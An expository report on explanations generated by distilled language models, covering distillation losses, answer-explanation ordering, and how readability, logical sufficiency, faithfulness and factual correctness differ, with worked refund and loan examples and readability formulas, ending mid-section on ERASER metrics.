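# Readable and logically faithful explanations from distilled models

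## What distilled models are and what it means for their explanations to be good

Knowledge distillation is a method for training a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs that a large one, the teacher, gives on many inputs. The student costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware, including phones. A language model's output is text, which now often includes a written explanation as well as an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists six such students, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which the company trained on the same 800,000 samples.

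A student model trained on explanations also generates them, usually in fluent prose. These explanations may fail to support the answer, misdescribe how the student reached it, or contain falsehoods. Whether reducing one of these problems makes another worse is an open question.

### Training on the teacher's text

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher writes a reasoning trace (step-by-step text that leads up to an answer) for every question in a training set. Engineers discard the examples in which the teacher's answer is wrong and train the student on the rest. This filter checks only the answer, so a muddled or false explanation stays in the data if it reaches the correct answer.

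Software cuts the teacher's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question $q$ and teacher text $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_S(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. Every token carries its own penalty. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss therefore rewards resemblance to what the teacher wrote. A valid argument in different words scores badly, and no term in the sum depends on whether a step follows from the one before, whether it is true, or whether the student makes any use of it. The answer itself may be one token at the end of several hundred, with no more weight than a comma.

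The method comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of training a student model to copy a teacher. The first matches the student's probabilities to the teacher's over the whole vocabulary at each word. The second trains the student on a single complete translation, the best one found by searching the teacher's outputs. In their German–English measurements, that translation held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, but the student still learned well from it. A teacher's explanation is likewise one of many texts it could have written. Kajitsuka and colleagues say that training on text dominates today because companies seldom release their models' token probabilities and because different model families split text into different tokens.

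In a newer family of methods, the student writes the text and the teacher gives guidance along it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that a student trained only to continue the teacher's sentences gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. The basic version still trains the student to match the teacher's preferences, so it still rewards resemblance, and Song and Zheng note that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still fall short of its competence. These methods also don't always make the student's answers more accurate. Kajitsuka and colleagues added a missing baseline, the students' accuracy before distillation, to an earlier set of experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, and found that most of the students were less accurate after distillation. Most did gain on harder puzzle-like tasks, which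 were chosen because the students had room to improve.

### Where the answer stands in relation to the explanation

A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so an explanation $e$ can influence an answer $a$ only if the explanation comes first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, gives equations for the two sequential cases. In explain-then-predict, the student draws $e$ from $p(e \mid q)$ and then $a$ from $p(a \mid q, e)$, so the answer can depend on the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the student draws $a$ from $p(a \mid q)$ and then $e$ from $p(e \mid q, a)$. The explanation might still describe correctly how the answer arose, but it played no part in producing it.

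Multitask training separates the two altogether. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, put a short prefix before each question. With the prefix "[label]" the student produces only an answer, and with "[rationale]" only an explanation. The training loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

in which $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Both outputs come from the question alone, $p(a \mid q)$ and $p(e \mid q)$. They share the student's weights, so practice in explaining can change how it answers in general. But no particular explanation can affect the particular answer it accompanies, and the two may contradict each other outright.

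Hsieh and colleagues wanted accuracy, and separating the explanation from the answer improved it. With students of 220 million parameters, multitask training reached 49.6 per cent on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Students that wrote the explanation and then the answer in one sequence reached 43.5 per cent, no better than students that had never seen an explanation. Multitask training was also more accurate on the other three datasets, by smaller margins. These models were small by today's standards, and recent reasoning models all write their trace first. Still, the multitask design is used in work on explanations for people. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) used it in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* to train students, and 117 participants then rated explanations that had played no causal part in the students' answers.

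Even when the explanation comes first, the answer may not depend on it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical question answering, tested this by cutting each reasoning trace off at successive steps, making the model answer immediately, and measuring the probability of the option it would eventually choose. Before any reasoning, that probability was 0.75 for the original model and 0.64 for the distilled one, compared with 0.25 by chance among four options. The distilled model committed to its answer somewhat later, and the researchers reject the idea that its reasoning is merely decorative, but the question alone already pointed fairly firmly to the answer.

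It also matters whether the teacher saw the answer before writing its explanation, which the finished text doesn't show. Hendriks and colleagues gave their teacher the question and the correct answer, and told it to explain. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) does the same, but instructs the teacher not to reveal the label in the explanation. The resulting text seems to reason towards a conclusion that the teacher had from the start. Students pick up the habit of starting from an answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), students solved mathematics problems without being shown the answers, and those whose teachers had seen the answers during distillation stated their own answers early more often than those whose teachers had not.

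### What a good explanation might be good at

The properties that researchers want in an explanation differ in what they compare the text with. Two of them concern the reader. Readability is how easily a person can follow the text, and plausibility is how convincing they find it. Writers often conflate the two, although a clear sentence may convince nobody and a dense, technical one may convince many people. Sun, for instance, defines plausibility as appearing understandable to users.

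An explanation is logically sufficient if its reasons guarantee the answer, so that nothing left unstated could change it. Predictive sufficiency is a weaker, statistical property, which requires only that the model still give nearly the same answer when it is given the stated reasons alone. A reason that accompanies the right answer in 95 cases out of 100 does well on predictive sufficiency but is not logically sufficient. Much of the literature on language models uses "sufficiency" to mean the statistical property.

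A faithful explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made separating faithfulness from plausibility a standard demand. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If it is not, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with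 how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the computation loses some of it. Measuring a trade-off with faithfulness requires such a scale.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to models that explain themselves. Their main example is a hypothetical model that predicts epilepsy and cites blood counts and serotonin levels, but actually relies on the number of days since the patient's last visit. Its explanation would reassure a doctor and mislead them. In another example, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, 120, but 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 is a more useful explanation for the student. Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

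An explanation is factually correct if its claims about the world are true, whatever part they played in the computation. In distillation, fidelity is how often the student gives the same output as its teacher. It does not measure explanations, and a student could agree with its teacher on every question but reach the answers in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently, for how well an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, mimics the original model.

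An explanation can be faithful to the student's computation, the teacher's computation, or a source text or body of facts. Unless stated otherwise, "faithful" here means faithful to the student's computation, since the student is the model in use. But the student learned its phrases from the teacher, so a sentence that accurately described the teacher's computation may be a poor description of the student's. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) sorts the sentences in a distilled model's trace by comparing how probable each one is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. Some sentences trace back mainly to the teacher, some to the original student, and some were equally likely under both.

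There is some evidence that distillation transfers more than phrasing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared which sentences drew the most attention inside a teacher and a student when both read the same 128 traces. The results were more similar after distillation than before. This suggests that the student comes to process the text more like the teacher, though two networks can attend to the same sentences without either working as those sentences describe.

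The third candidate, the source text, is common in work on summaries. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in small distilled models to mean sticking to the document without inventing things. This sense is closer to factual correctness than to anything about the model's computation.

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) builds the explanation into the student's computation. One network selects words from the input as the explanation, and a second network predicts the answer from those words alone, which guarantees that the selected words are the ones the prediction used. The design does not explain why the first network selected them, and explanations written in free prose have no such guarantee.

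### One question, four explanations

This invented example shows how the properties differ. A shop refunds any item returned within 30 days with the receipt, unless it was a clearance item. Ana bought a kettle at full price on 1 June and brings it back on 20 June with the receipt. Four student models are asked whether the shop owes her a refund. All correctly answer yes, but each gives its own explanation.

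| Explanation | Readable | Logically sufficient | Faithful to the student | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "She came back well within the thirty days." | Yes | No | Depends on the student | Yes |
| B. "The rule has three conditions. Condition one is at most 30 days. From 1 June to 20 June is 19 days. 19 is at most 30, so condition one holds. Condition two is a receipt. Ana has the receipt, so condition two holds. Condition three is that the kettle was not on clearance. Ana paid full price. A full-price item is not a clearance item, so condition three holds. All three hold." | Tedious | Yes | Depends on the student | Yes |
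| C. "She returned a full-price kettle after 19 days and has her receipt." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D. "She has her receipt, paid full price, and only 9 days have passed." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Explanation A is not sufficient, because it would also fit a customer who had lost her receipt, and that customer would get nothing. When we judge sufficiency here, we hold the shop's rule fixed and let the unstated facts of the case vary. Most readers would still accept A, because they unconsciously fill in the missing conditions from the question.

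The entries for C and D depend on facts about the students that do not appear in the text. Suppose that the student that wrote C answers yes to every refund question containing the word "receipt". It would still answer yes if Ana's return were on 20 August, 80 days after the purchase. The same explanation would be faithful if it came from a student that had checked the three conditions. Suppose that the student that wrote D did check them but miscounted the days as nine. D is false, but it is more informative than C, because a reader who checks the dates will find the error and can guess that this student will make mistakes on returns just after the deadline. The same check would find no error in C, so the reader would have no warning that its student would also approve the August return.

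### Putting the question so that evidence can bear on it

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the drive to make explanations plausible may make them less faithful. They reason that models are trained on human-written text and then on the approval of human raters, and that both favour what sounds right to people. This is a good reason to expect plausible text, but it is not yet a measurement of how much faithfulness falls as plausibility rises.

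To test whether raising one property of the explanations lowers another, an experiment would keep the student and the questions fixed and change only the explanations. This is straightforward if the student answers before explaining, because rewriting the explanation doesn't change the answer. If the explanation comes first, rewriting it can change the answer, so the comparison must also include accuracy. Many experiments instead train two students differently and compare them. Those results are harder to interpret because the students may differ in accuracy or in how they compute their answers, and the comparison depends on how closely they match in starting model, training questions and amount of text.

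Finding a student whose explanations are readable but unfaithful is not enough to show that readability and faithfulness affect each other. The distillation loss rewards resemblance to a fluent teacher and has no term for faithfulness, so such students would turn up even if neither property affected the other.

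## What logical sufficiency requires and why it lengthens explanations

The definition of logical sufficiency explains part of its relation to readability. A sufficient explanation has to rule out every case in which the answer would have been different, which often requires adding conditions. In the refund example, the explanation had to include the date, the receipt and the full price. The number of conditions needed depends on the model's rule and on which cases count as possible.

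### Sufficient reasons

The exact definition comes from work on classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An input is a list of feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and the classifier $\tau$ gives it the class $c$. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define an abductive explanation as a set of features $X$ that satisfies

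$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \tau(x) = c$$

and would no longer do so if it lost any of its members. In words, every input that shares these values gets the same class, whatever its other features are. The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche and his co-authors call the same thing a sufficient reason. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) equates it, for yes-or-no classifiers, with the older notion of a prime-implicant explanation. A set that guarantees the class but may include superfluous features is a "weak" abductive explanation in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023). Below, any set that guarantees the class counts as a sufficient reason, and one with nothing to spare is a minimal sufficient reason.

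Suppose a bank has distilled its loan model into a student model, a small decision tree that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The bank records four yes-or-no features for each applicant: no past default (D), high income (I), a guarantor (G) and employment (E). The student approves a loan when $D \land (I \lor G)$ holds, that is, when the applicant has never defaulted and has a high income or a guarantor. It ignores employment. For an applicant with all four features, {D, I} is a minimal sufficient reason, because the student approves anyone with those two features. So is {D, G}. The set {D} is not sufficient, since an applicant who has never defaulted may lack both a high income and a guarantor.

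*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents a procedure that finds minimal reasons by elimination. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, searches for an input that keeps the fixed values but gets a different class. If one exists, the procedure fixes the feature again. For the loan applicant, freeing E and then G changes nothing, but also freeing I or D allows a refusal, so the procedure returns {D, I}. If it had tried I before G, it would have returned {D, G}, and a reader who sees only one of these reasons does not learn about the other.

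Elimination calls the solver once per feature. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), a study of linear models, points out that minimal reasons for the same input can differ in size. Finding the smallest is much harder, and in the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features.

Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features each, and computed a minimal reason for every example. The reasons kept 60.5 per cent of the features on average, ranging from 28.5 per cent for a dataset of US Congress voting records to 86.7 per cent for the worst dataset. In most of the datasets, some inputs needed every feature. The search for the smallest reasons finished within its half-hour limit on only nine datasets, where it cut the average from about 58 per cent of the features to about 53. A better search therefore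 shortens the reasons only slightly, and most of their length comes from the networks' own rules and from the demand for a guarantee.

On images of handwritten digits, explanations for networks that distinguished two digits, such as 1 and 3, needed 64 per cent of the 784 pixels on average. The procedure freed pixels from the top left corner onwards, so in the published examples the reason consisted of the lower part of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that this is logically correct but may not help a user see why the image got its label. They got more recognisable pictures, with an equally strong guarantee, by freeing the pixels far from the centre first, so the choice of order can somewhat improve readability.

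They trained four networks separately on the voting records and found a minimal reason why each classified the same member of Congress as a Republican. The four reasons were all different, and each contained three to five votes. In distillation, a teacher and a student that agree on an answer may likewise need different explanations for it, even if both are accurate.

The method requires the whole network to be written as constraints. These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 20 neurons, whereas DeepSeek's smallest student model has 1.5 billion parameters. For a language model of that size, researchers have to use weaker tests, or check the logic of the model's sentences instead of its computation.

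### Settling for a high probability

A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, meaning every way of filling in the features that it leaves out. The relaxed version requires only that it hold with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_x\big[\tau(x) = c \;\big|\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \ge \delta.$$

In the loan example, {D} has eight completions, since I, G and E can each be yes or no. The student approves six of them, so with $\delta = 0.75$, "she has never defaulted" is a good enough explanation. It is half the length of either minimal sufficient reason, but it also holds for the two completions the student refuses.

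That 75 per cent is the probability when all completions are equally likely. At a bank where 20 per cent of applicants have a high income and, independently, 10 per cent have a guarantor, the student would approve only 28 per cent of those who have never defaulted. The explanation and the student are the same, but the probability is less than half as high because different people are applying. A strict sufficient reason holds for every applicant, so a change in who applies doesn't affect it.

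Under the relaxed version, adding a true and relevant fact can also weaken an explanation. Suppose an applicant has no default, a high income and a job, but no guarantor. The student approves her, and {D} again has a probability of 75 per cent. If the explanation also mentions that she has no guarantor, approval depends on her income alone, and the probability drops to 50 per cent. A strict sufficient reason remains sufficient when such facts are added.

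This complicates the search because removing features one at a time may stop at a set that fails if any single feature is removed, even though removing several at once would leave a much smaller set that passes. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* accepts the larger sets as an approximation. Solving the problem exactly is harder than solving the strict version. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) proved that finding a small set that passes combines a search over sets with a count of completions for each, and placed the problem in a class thought to be much harder than ordinary hard search problems. Tests on language models estimate a related statistical score from samples, without any guarantee.

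### Students that are simple enough to read

Designers hope that some students need no separate explanation because a person can read the whole model. The loan student is one of these. Suppose its teacher approves a loan when $D \land (G \lor (I \land E))$ holds, so that a high income counts only if the applicant also has a job. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible applicants, and the two models agree on 15 of them. The exception is an applicant with no default, a high income, no guarantor and no job, whom the student approves and the teacher refuses.

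For the applicant with all four features, the possible reasons compare as follows. The percentages are the share of completions that each model approves.

| Stated reason | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| {D} | 75% | 62.5% |
| {D, I} | 100% | 75% |
| {D, G} | 100% | 100% |
| {D, I, E} | 100%, but E is superfluous | 100% |

A fidelity of 94 per cent does not show which explanations hold for both models. {D, G} is sufficient for both. {D, I} is sufficient for the student and faithful to it, but does not guarantee the teacher's decision. This does no harm if the bank uses the student to make decisions, but if it uses the teacher and publishes the student as an explanation, an unemployed applicant with a high income has good grounds for complaint.

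The student could match its teacher on the last applicant by adding a test for employment, but this would make the tree bigger, and matching a real teacher would require a great many such additions. This is the usual trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility, because limiting the student's size keeps it readable but also prevents it from matching the teacher on every input.

Even a readable tree can lead to explanations that include unnecessary features. Suppose the loan student tests income first, then the guarantor, then past defaults. An applicant with a low income, a guarantor and no default passes through all three tests, so the obvious explanation lists all three. Only the guarantor and the lack of defaults, {D, G}, are necessary, and the low income counted against her. The sufficient reason here is therefore shorter than the explanation people would naturally read off the tree.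 *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that the number of unnecessary features can grow without limit as the number of features grows, and concludes that even the best "interpretable" models still need explaining.

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares the accuracy of a decision tree with that of the neural network it learns from. Each branching point in the tree holds a learned filter, which gives every pixel a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. On handwritten digits, the teacher network reached 99.21 per cent accuracy. A tree eight levels deep reached 94.45 per cent when it learned from the true labels and 96.76 per cent when it learned from the teacher's outputs, so distillation recovered about half of the gap. These figures measure accuracy, and fidelity to the teacher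 could be higher or lower. The path to an answer is only eight decisions long, short enough to follow, but each decision depends on the whole image. A viewer can see from the eight filters roughly which strokes matter, but a logically sufficient reason would still have to name individual pixels, probably many of them.

Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, start from a fairly simple teacher, which applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results. The functions come from forests of decision trees, so their graphs are jagged, and the student replaces each graph with a few straight segments. Five or six control points, where the segments meet, are usually enough, and the result fits into a few lines of source code. One example predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Being 18 adds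 3.13 to the score, being 21 adds 0.59, and being 46 or older subtracts 0.72. Having no prior offences subtracts 0.84, and having 38 adds 2.15. From these numbers alone, a reader can work out that an 18-year-old with a clean record scores higher on the two features together than a 46-year-old with 38 prior offences.

In an additive model like this, sufficient reasons are easy to calculate by assuming that the omitted features count against the prediction as much as they can. The printed code lists two more features, length of stay and type of charge, which can lower the score by at most 0.19 and 0.04. If the model had only these four features, and a positive score meant a prediction of reoffending, being 18 would be a sufficient reason by itself, because the score would still be at least 3.13 − 0.84 − 0.19 − 0.04, or about 2.06. Being 21 adds only 0.59, which the other three features could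 outweigh, so explaining the same prediction for a 21-year-old would take more than age, even though the same code produces both scores.

Ravina and colleagues argue that losing this detail mostly does no harm. People reading a jagged graph already ignore the small bumps, each in their own way, so a student that removes the bumps and keeps nearly the same accuracy gives everyone the same picture. If short curves cannot match the teacher's accuracy, the researchers suspect that the teacher depends on something no person could follow. This approach is sensible for an organisation choosing which model to use, but it is less helpful to someone already affected by the jagged teacher's output, because one of the bumps may have decided the case.

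*Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022) uses students that are simpler in form but much larger. Their teachers are three neural networks that read hospital discharge summaries and assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. For each code, a separate linear student learns to reproduce the teacher's probability by adding up a weight for every word, with about 50,000 weights in all. The explanation is the run of words in the summary with the highest average weight. For a code meaning a foreign body in the main bronchus, the student of one teacher, DR-CAML, picked out a passage about a bronchoscopy that showed a large mucus plug. DR-CAML's built-in method highlighted almost the same words, which a clinician in an earlier study had rated highly informative.

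"Faithful" in the paper's title means that the student's outputs agree with the teacher's, which this report calls fidelity. The three students scored 0.794, 0.736 and 0.838 on a scale where 1 means that student and teacher put all cases in the same order. Linear models of the same size, trained on the true codes without seeing the teachers, scored 0.036, 0.204 and 0.587. Copying the teachers clearly improved agreement on the ordering, but not always on yes-or-no decisions. For the teacher called HAN, the model trained on the true codes matched the teacher's decisions slightly better than the student did, with an F1 score of 0.511 against 0.454. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true positives that it finds.

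Results on the true codes show the same gap between ranking and decisions. DR-CAML's student nearly matched its teacher in ranking patients for a given code (0.901 against 0.906, where 0.5 is chance), but its F1 score was only 0.326 against the teacher's 0.536. Some of the F1 difference may be due to a fixed cut-off that was poorly suited to the student. But explanations are usually about decisions, so excellent ranking alone does not make the student a reliable basis for explaining its teacher.

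The highlighted passage also doesn't guarantee even the student's own output, because other words in the same summary carry negative weights and could cancel it out. A reader who wants a guarantee has to take those words into account, and hospital summaries are long. Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that an explanation typically can't be both concise and a perfect description, and they chose a concise one.

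### From features to sentences

Most students in this literature write prose, which has no list of features to fix, but the definition still applies. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) treats sufficient reasons as a case of logic-based abduction, in which a set of rules $R$ and a set of reasons $X$ together entail an outcome $M$, written $R \cup X \models M$. For a written explanation, $R$ is whatever the question states or the parties have agreed on, $X$ is the sentences of the explanation, and $M$ is the answer. The explanation is logically sufficient if nobody could consistently accept the premises and the explanation but deny the answer.

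The definition also requires $R$ and $X$ to be consistent, because a contradiction entails everything. In the refund example, explanation D included the claim that only nine days had passed. The explanation is sufficient given the shop's rule alone. But if the premises also include the dates of purchase and return, they contradict "nine days", and a proof using both the dates and the claim could establish either that the shop owes Ana a refund or that it doesn't.

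People seldom write explanations that meet this standard. Asked why "a man is playing a guitar" implies "a person is playing an instrument", most would answer that a guitar is an instrument. The argument also requires that a man is a person, which is too obvious to mention. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) examined human-written explanations from three datasets widely used to train and evaluate models. Most were not valid arguments, either because they were incomplete or because they contained clear logical errors. Models that learn to write this way will leave similar gaps, and the gaps will be counted as correct when their output is compared with the human text.

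Software can find such gaps and sometimes fill them. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs. The language model translates the premise, explanation and conclusion into logic and sketches a proof. If the prover can't complete the proof, it returns the step that failed, and the language model rewrites the explanation and tries again. With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36 to 84 per cent on a dataset of everyday sentence pairs, and from 12 to 55 per cent and 2 to 37 per cent on two datasets of science questions. The science explanations chain more facts together, so there are more places where a premise can be missing. When the repair adds a missing premise, the explanation gets longer.

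A pass shows only that the translated argument is valid. If the language model produces malformed logic, the prover rejects it. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because the prover can't detect the error. The model could translate "A refund requires a receipt" as "anyone with a receipt gets a refund", and explanation A with the receipt added would then pass, even for clearance items. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan et al., 2025) addresses both this loss of meaning in translation and the repair of malformed logic, and reports large gains on the same three datasets. However, no prover can certify that a formula means what the sentence meant, so a person or another model still has to judge that.

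### Whether omitted common knowledge is harmless

One reply is that these gaps do not matter, because nobody is misled by the omission of "a man is a person" and spelling out such things would make an explanation worse. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives this reply a philosophical basis. On its account, a reason becomes an explanation only in relation to someone who asks. The reason must be relevant to the purpose of the question and help the hearer act in a more informed way, but it need only be approximately true. For example, if someone asks why a car is red, "Because no one painted it blue" is no use in a physics lesson but is a good explanation in a workshop with an order to repaint red cars blue. It is still far from logically sufficient, since a car that no one painted blue could be any colour.

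Yu's team put a version of the reply to the test. The strict definition makes a reason hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues add a formula $\varphi$ for background knowledge and require the guarantee to hold only where $\varphi$ is true:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \big[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \tau(x) = c\big].$$

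They extracted the knowledge automatically from training data, as rules like "if someone is a husband, he is married". Using it cut the average size of the smallest reasons for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, from 7.46 features to 3.65 on a dataset about income and from 9.51 to 5.58 on one about reoffending. The effect was smaller on a dataset about lending, where reasons for another type of model fell only from 1.99 to 1.80. In at least the first two cases, much of the length of sufficient reasons comes from ruling out cases that never arise, and readers lose nothing when that part is left out.

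The shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules they depend on. There were around 2,000 rules per dataset, and they held in about 99 per cent of cases on average in data not used to extract them. In the loan example, suppose that everyone in the bank's records with a high income also has a job. Given that rule, {D, I} becomes sufficient for the teacher as well, and the teacher and student agree on every applicant consistent with the rule. If a retired woman with a high income and no guarantor then applies, the teacher refuses her, and an explanation that held for all previous applicants is wrong for her. The missing premise matters most to people like her, who are exceptions to the rule.

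Background knowledge can also make a reason both shorter and harder to understand. Yu and colleagues construct a case that amounts to a vote by three referees, in which two yes votes are enough for acceptance. The first two referees vote yes and the third votes no. If it is known that the first two always vote yes whenever the third votes no, then "the third referee voted no" is a sufficient reason for acceptance. This reason is only one feature long, but it would baffle anyone who did not have the background rule in mind.

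To guard against such surprises, the same researchers identify the rules that a shortened reason depends on. They remove the rules one at a time and keep a rule only if the guarantee fails without it. A reader can inspect the remaining rules and reject any that look wrong. Printing them lengthens the explanation again, so it seems sensible to show them only on request or when a rule is known to have exceptions.

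They also found that background knowledge lengthens answers to the question "why not?". On the income data, the smallest set of changes that would alter a prediction grew from 1.00 to 1.60 features. The shorter answers had relied on changes no applicant could make, such as becoming married while still being listed as "not in a family".

The reply has another weakness for distilled students. When a person omits a premise, listeners assume the speaker knows it. The sentence "she has never defaulted and has a high income" could come from the loan teacher, which omits employment because high earners nearly always have jobs. It could also come from a student that learned its wording from the teacher but has no test for employment. The reader supplies the missing premise in both cases, but only the teacher's rule includes it. Treating an omission as harmless therefore requires evidence about the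 student's behaviour, such as its answers on applicants without jobs.

### How much length the reasons themselves take up

Two studies from 2026 measured how length changes when a language model turns formal reasons into prose. Neither tested a distilled student, but both had the full list of reasons to compare the prose against, which audits of students usually lack.

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot and a person inspecting metal cases together 18 times. Their software used an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing inferences, to compare every pair of runs and write out the result. At the most detailed level, these texts averaged 1,789 words. A language model with 20 billion parameters condensed them to an average of 132 words, and a standard readability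 score rose from 48 to 85 (higher is easier). The team estimated that reading time fell from about seven minutes to 32 seconds, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute, but did not time any readers.

Much of what disappeared was repetition. The formal text in their printed example first states that Plan X has a cost called "Plan X cost" and only later gives its value, while the condensed version keeps every figure and states it once. So formal explanations can be long for reasons unrelated to sufficiency. It is less certain that the other condensed texts kept everything, because the researchers compared word counts before and after, and the score would be the same if the new text had swapped the two plans throughout. The model also failed badly on one pair, producing 941 words with a worse readability score than the original.

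In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) checked the content reason by reason. Their system answers questions about optimised plans, such as why a degree plan does not put a programming course in the fourth semester. It adds two constraints to the problem, the user's alternative and a requirement that the result be at least as good, and a solver returns a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold. This set is closely related to a minimal sufficient reason. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* explains that finding such a reason amounts to denying the outcome and looking for a minimal contradiction.

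GPT-4o then wrote the explanation, either from a plain list of the constraints or from a graph that also showed which ones were connected. For the programming course, the explanation from the graph included all eight reasons and the one from the list only three. The graph raised the average share of reasons mentioned from 64 to 84 per cent over 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans, and from 69 to 85 per cent over another 65 for project schedules. When there were fewer than five reasons, the model included them all even from the plain list. Because the sets are minimal, if an explanation leaves out even one constraint, the rest no longer rule out the user's alternative by themselves. An explanation that mentions 84 per cent of them may be helpful, but it is not logically sufficient unless the reader can supply the rest.

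Explanations lengthened almost in proportion to the number of reasons they gave. For degree plans, explanations from the graph mentioned 31 per cent more reasons and used 32 per cent more words (82 instead of 62). For project schedules, they mentioned 23 per cent more reasons and used 26 per cent more words (107 instead of 85). Lera-Leri and colleagues nevertheless found no loss of readability on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. For degree plans, the index was 20.8 with the graph and 20.9 without it. For project schedules, it improved from 16.5 to 15.6 with the graph. The index depends on sentence length and the share of long words, so adding more sentences of the same kind does not change the score.

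## Automatic tests of readability, sufficiency and faithfulness

Formulas such as the Gunning Fog Index score a text's readability without a human reader. Researchers have also built automatic scores for sufficiency and faithfulness. Most of these require running the model again on altered inputs, so they take more compute, but researchers can still apply them to thousands of explanations. Each score measures something slightly different from the property it stands for, and a distilled student can score well for reasons other than having that property.

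### Readability formulas

Rudolf Flesch published his reading-ease formula in 1948, and it is still among the most widely used:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

A higher score means an easier text. Explanation C in the refund example, "She returned a full-price kettle after 19 days and has her receipt", has 12 words, 18 syllables and one sentence, so its score is 206.835 − 12.18 − 126.9, or about 68. A scores 93, B 81 and D 96. D scores highest although it is false, and B scores above C although it is tedious, because it consists of ten short sentences.

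The formula doesn't depend on what the words mean. "She has her receipt, so the shop owes her a refund" scores 96, and so does "The shop owes her a refund, so she has her receipt", which reverses the inference. If the writer drops "so" and splits the first version into two sentences, the score rises to 100. Training a student to raise this score might therefore teach it to leave out the words that connect its reasons to its answers. But a valid argument stays valid when it is split into shorter sentences that keep the connections, so a good Flesch score is compatible with any degree of logical sufficiency.

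### Keeping the stated reasons and removing them

The usual scores for predictive sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets of text that support each label. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the words that the explanation picks out, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability the model gives to its original answer $y$. Then

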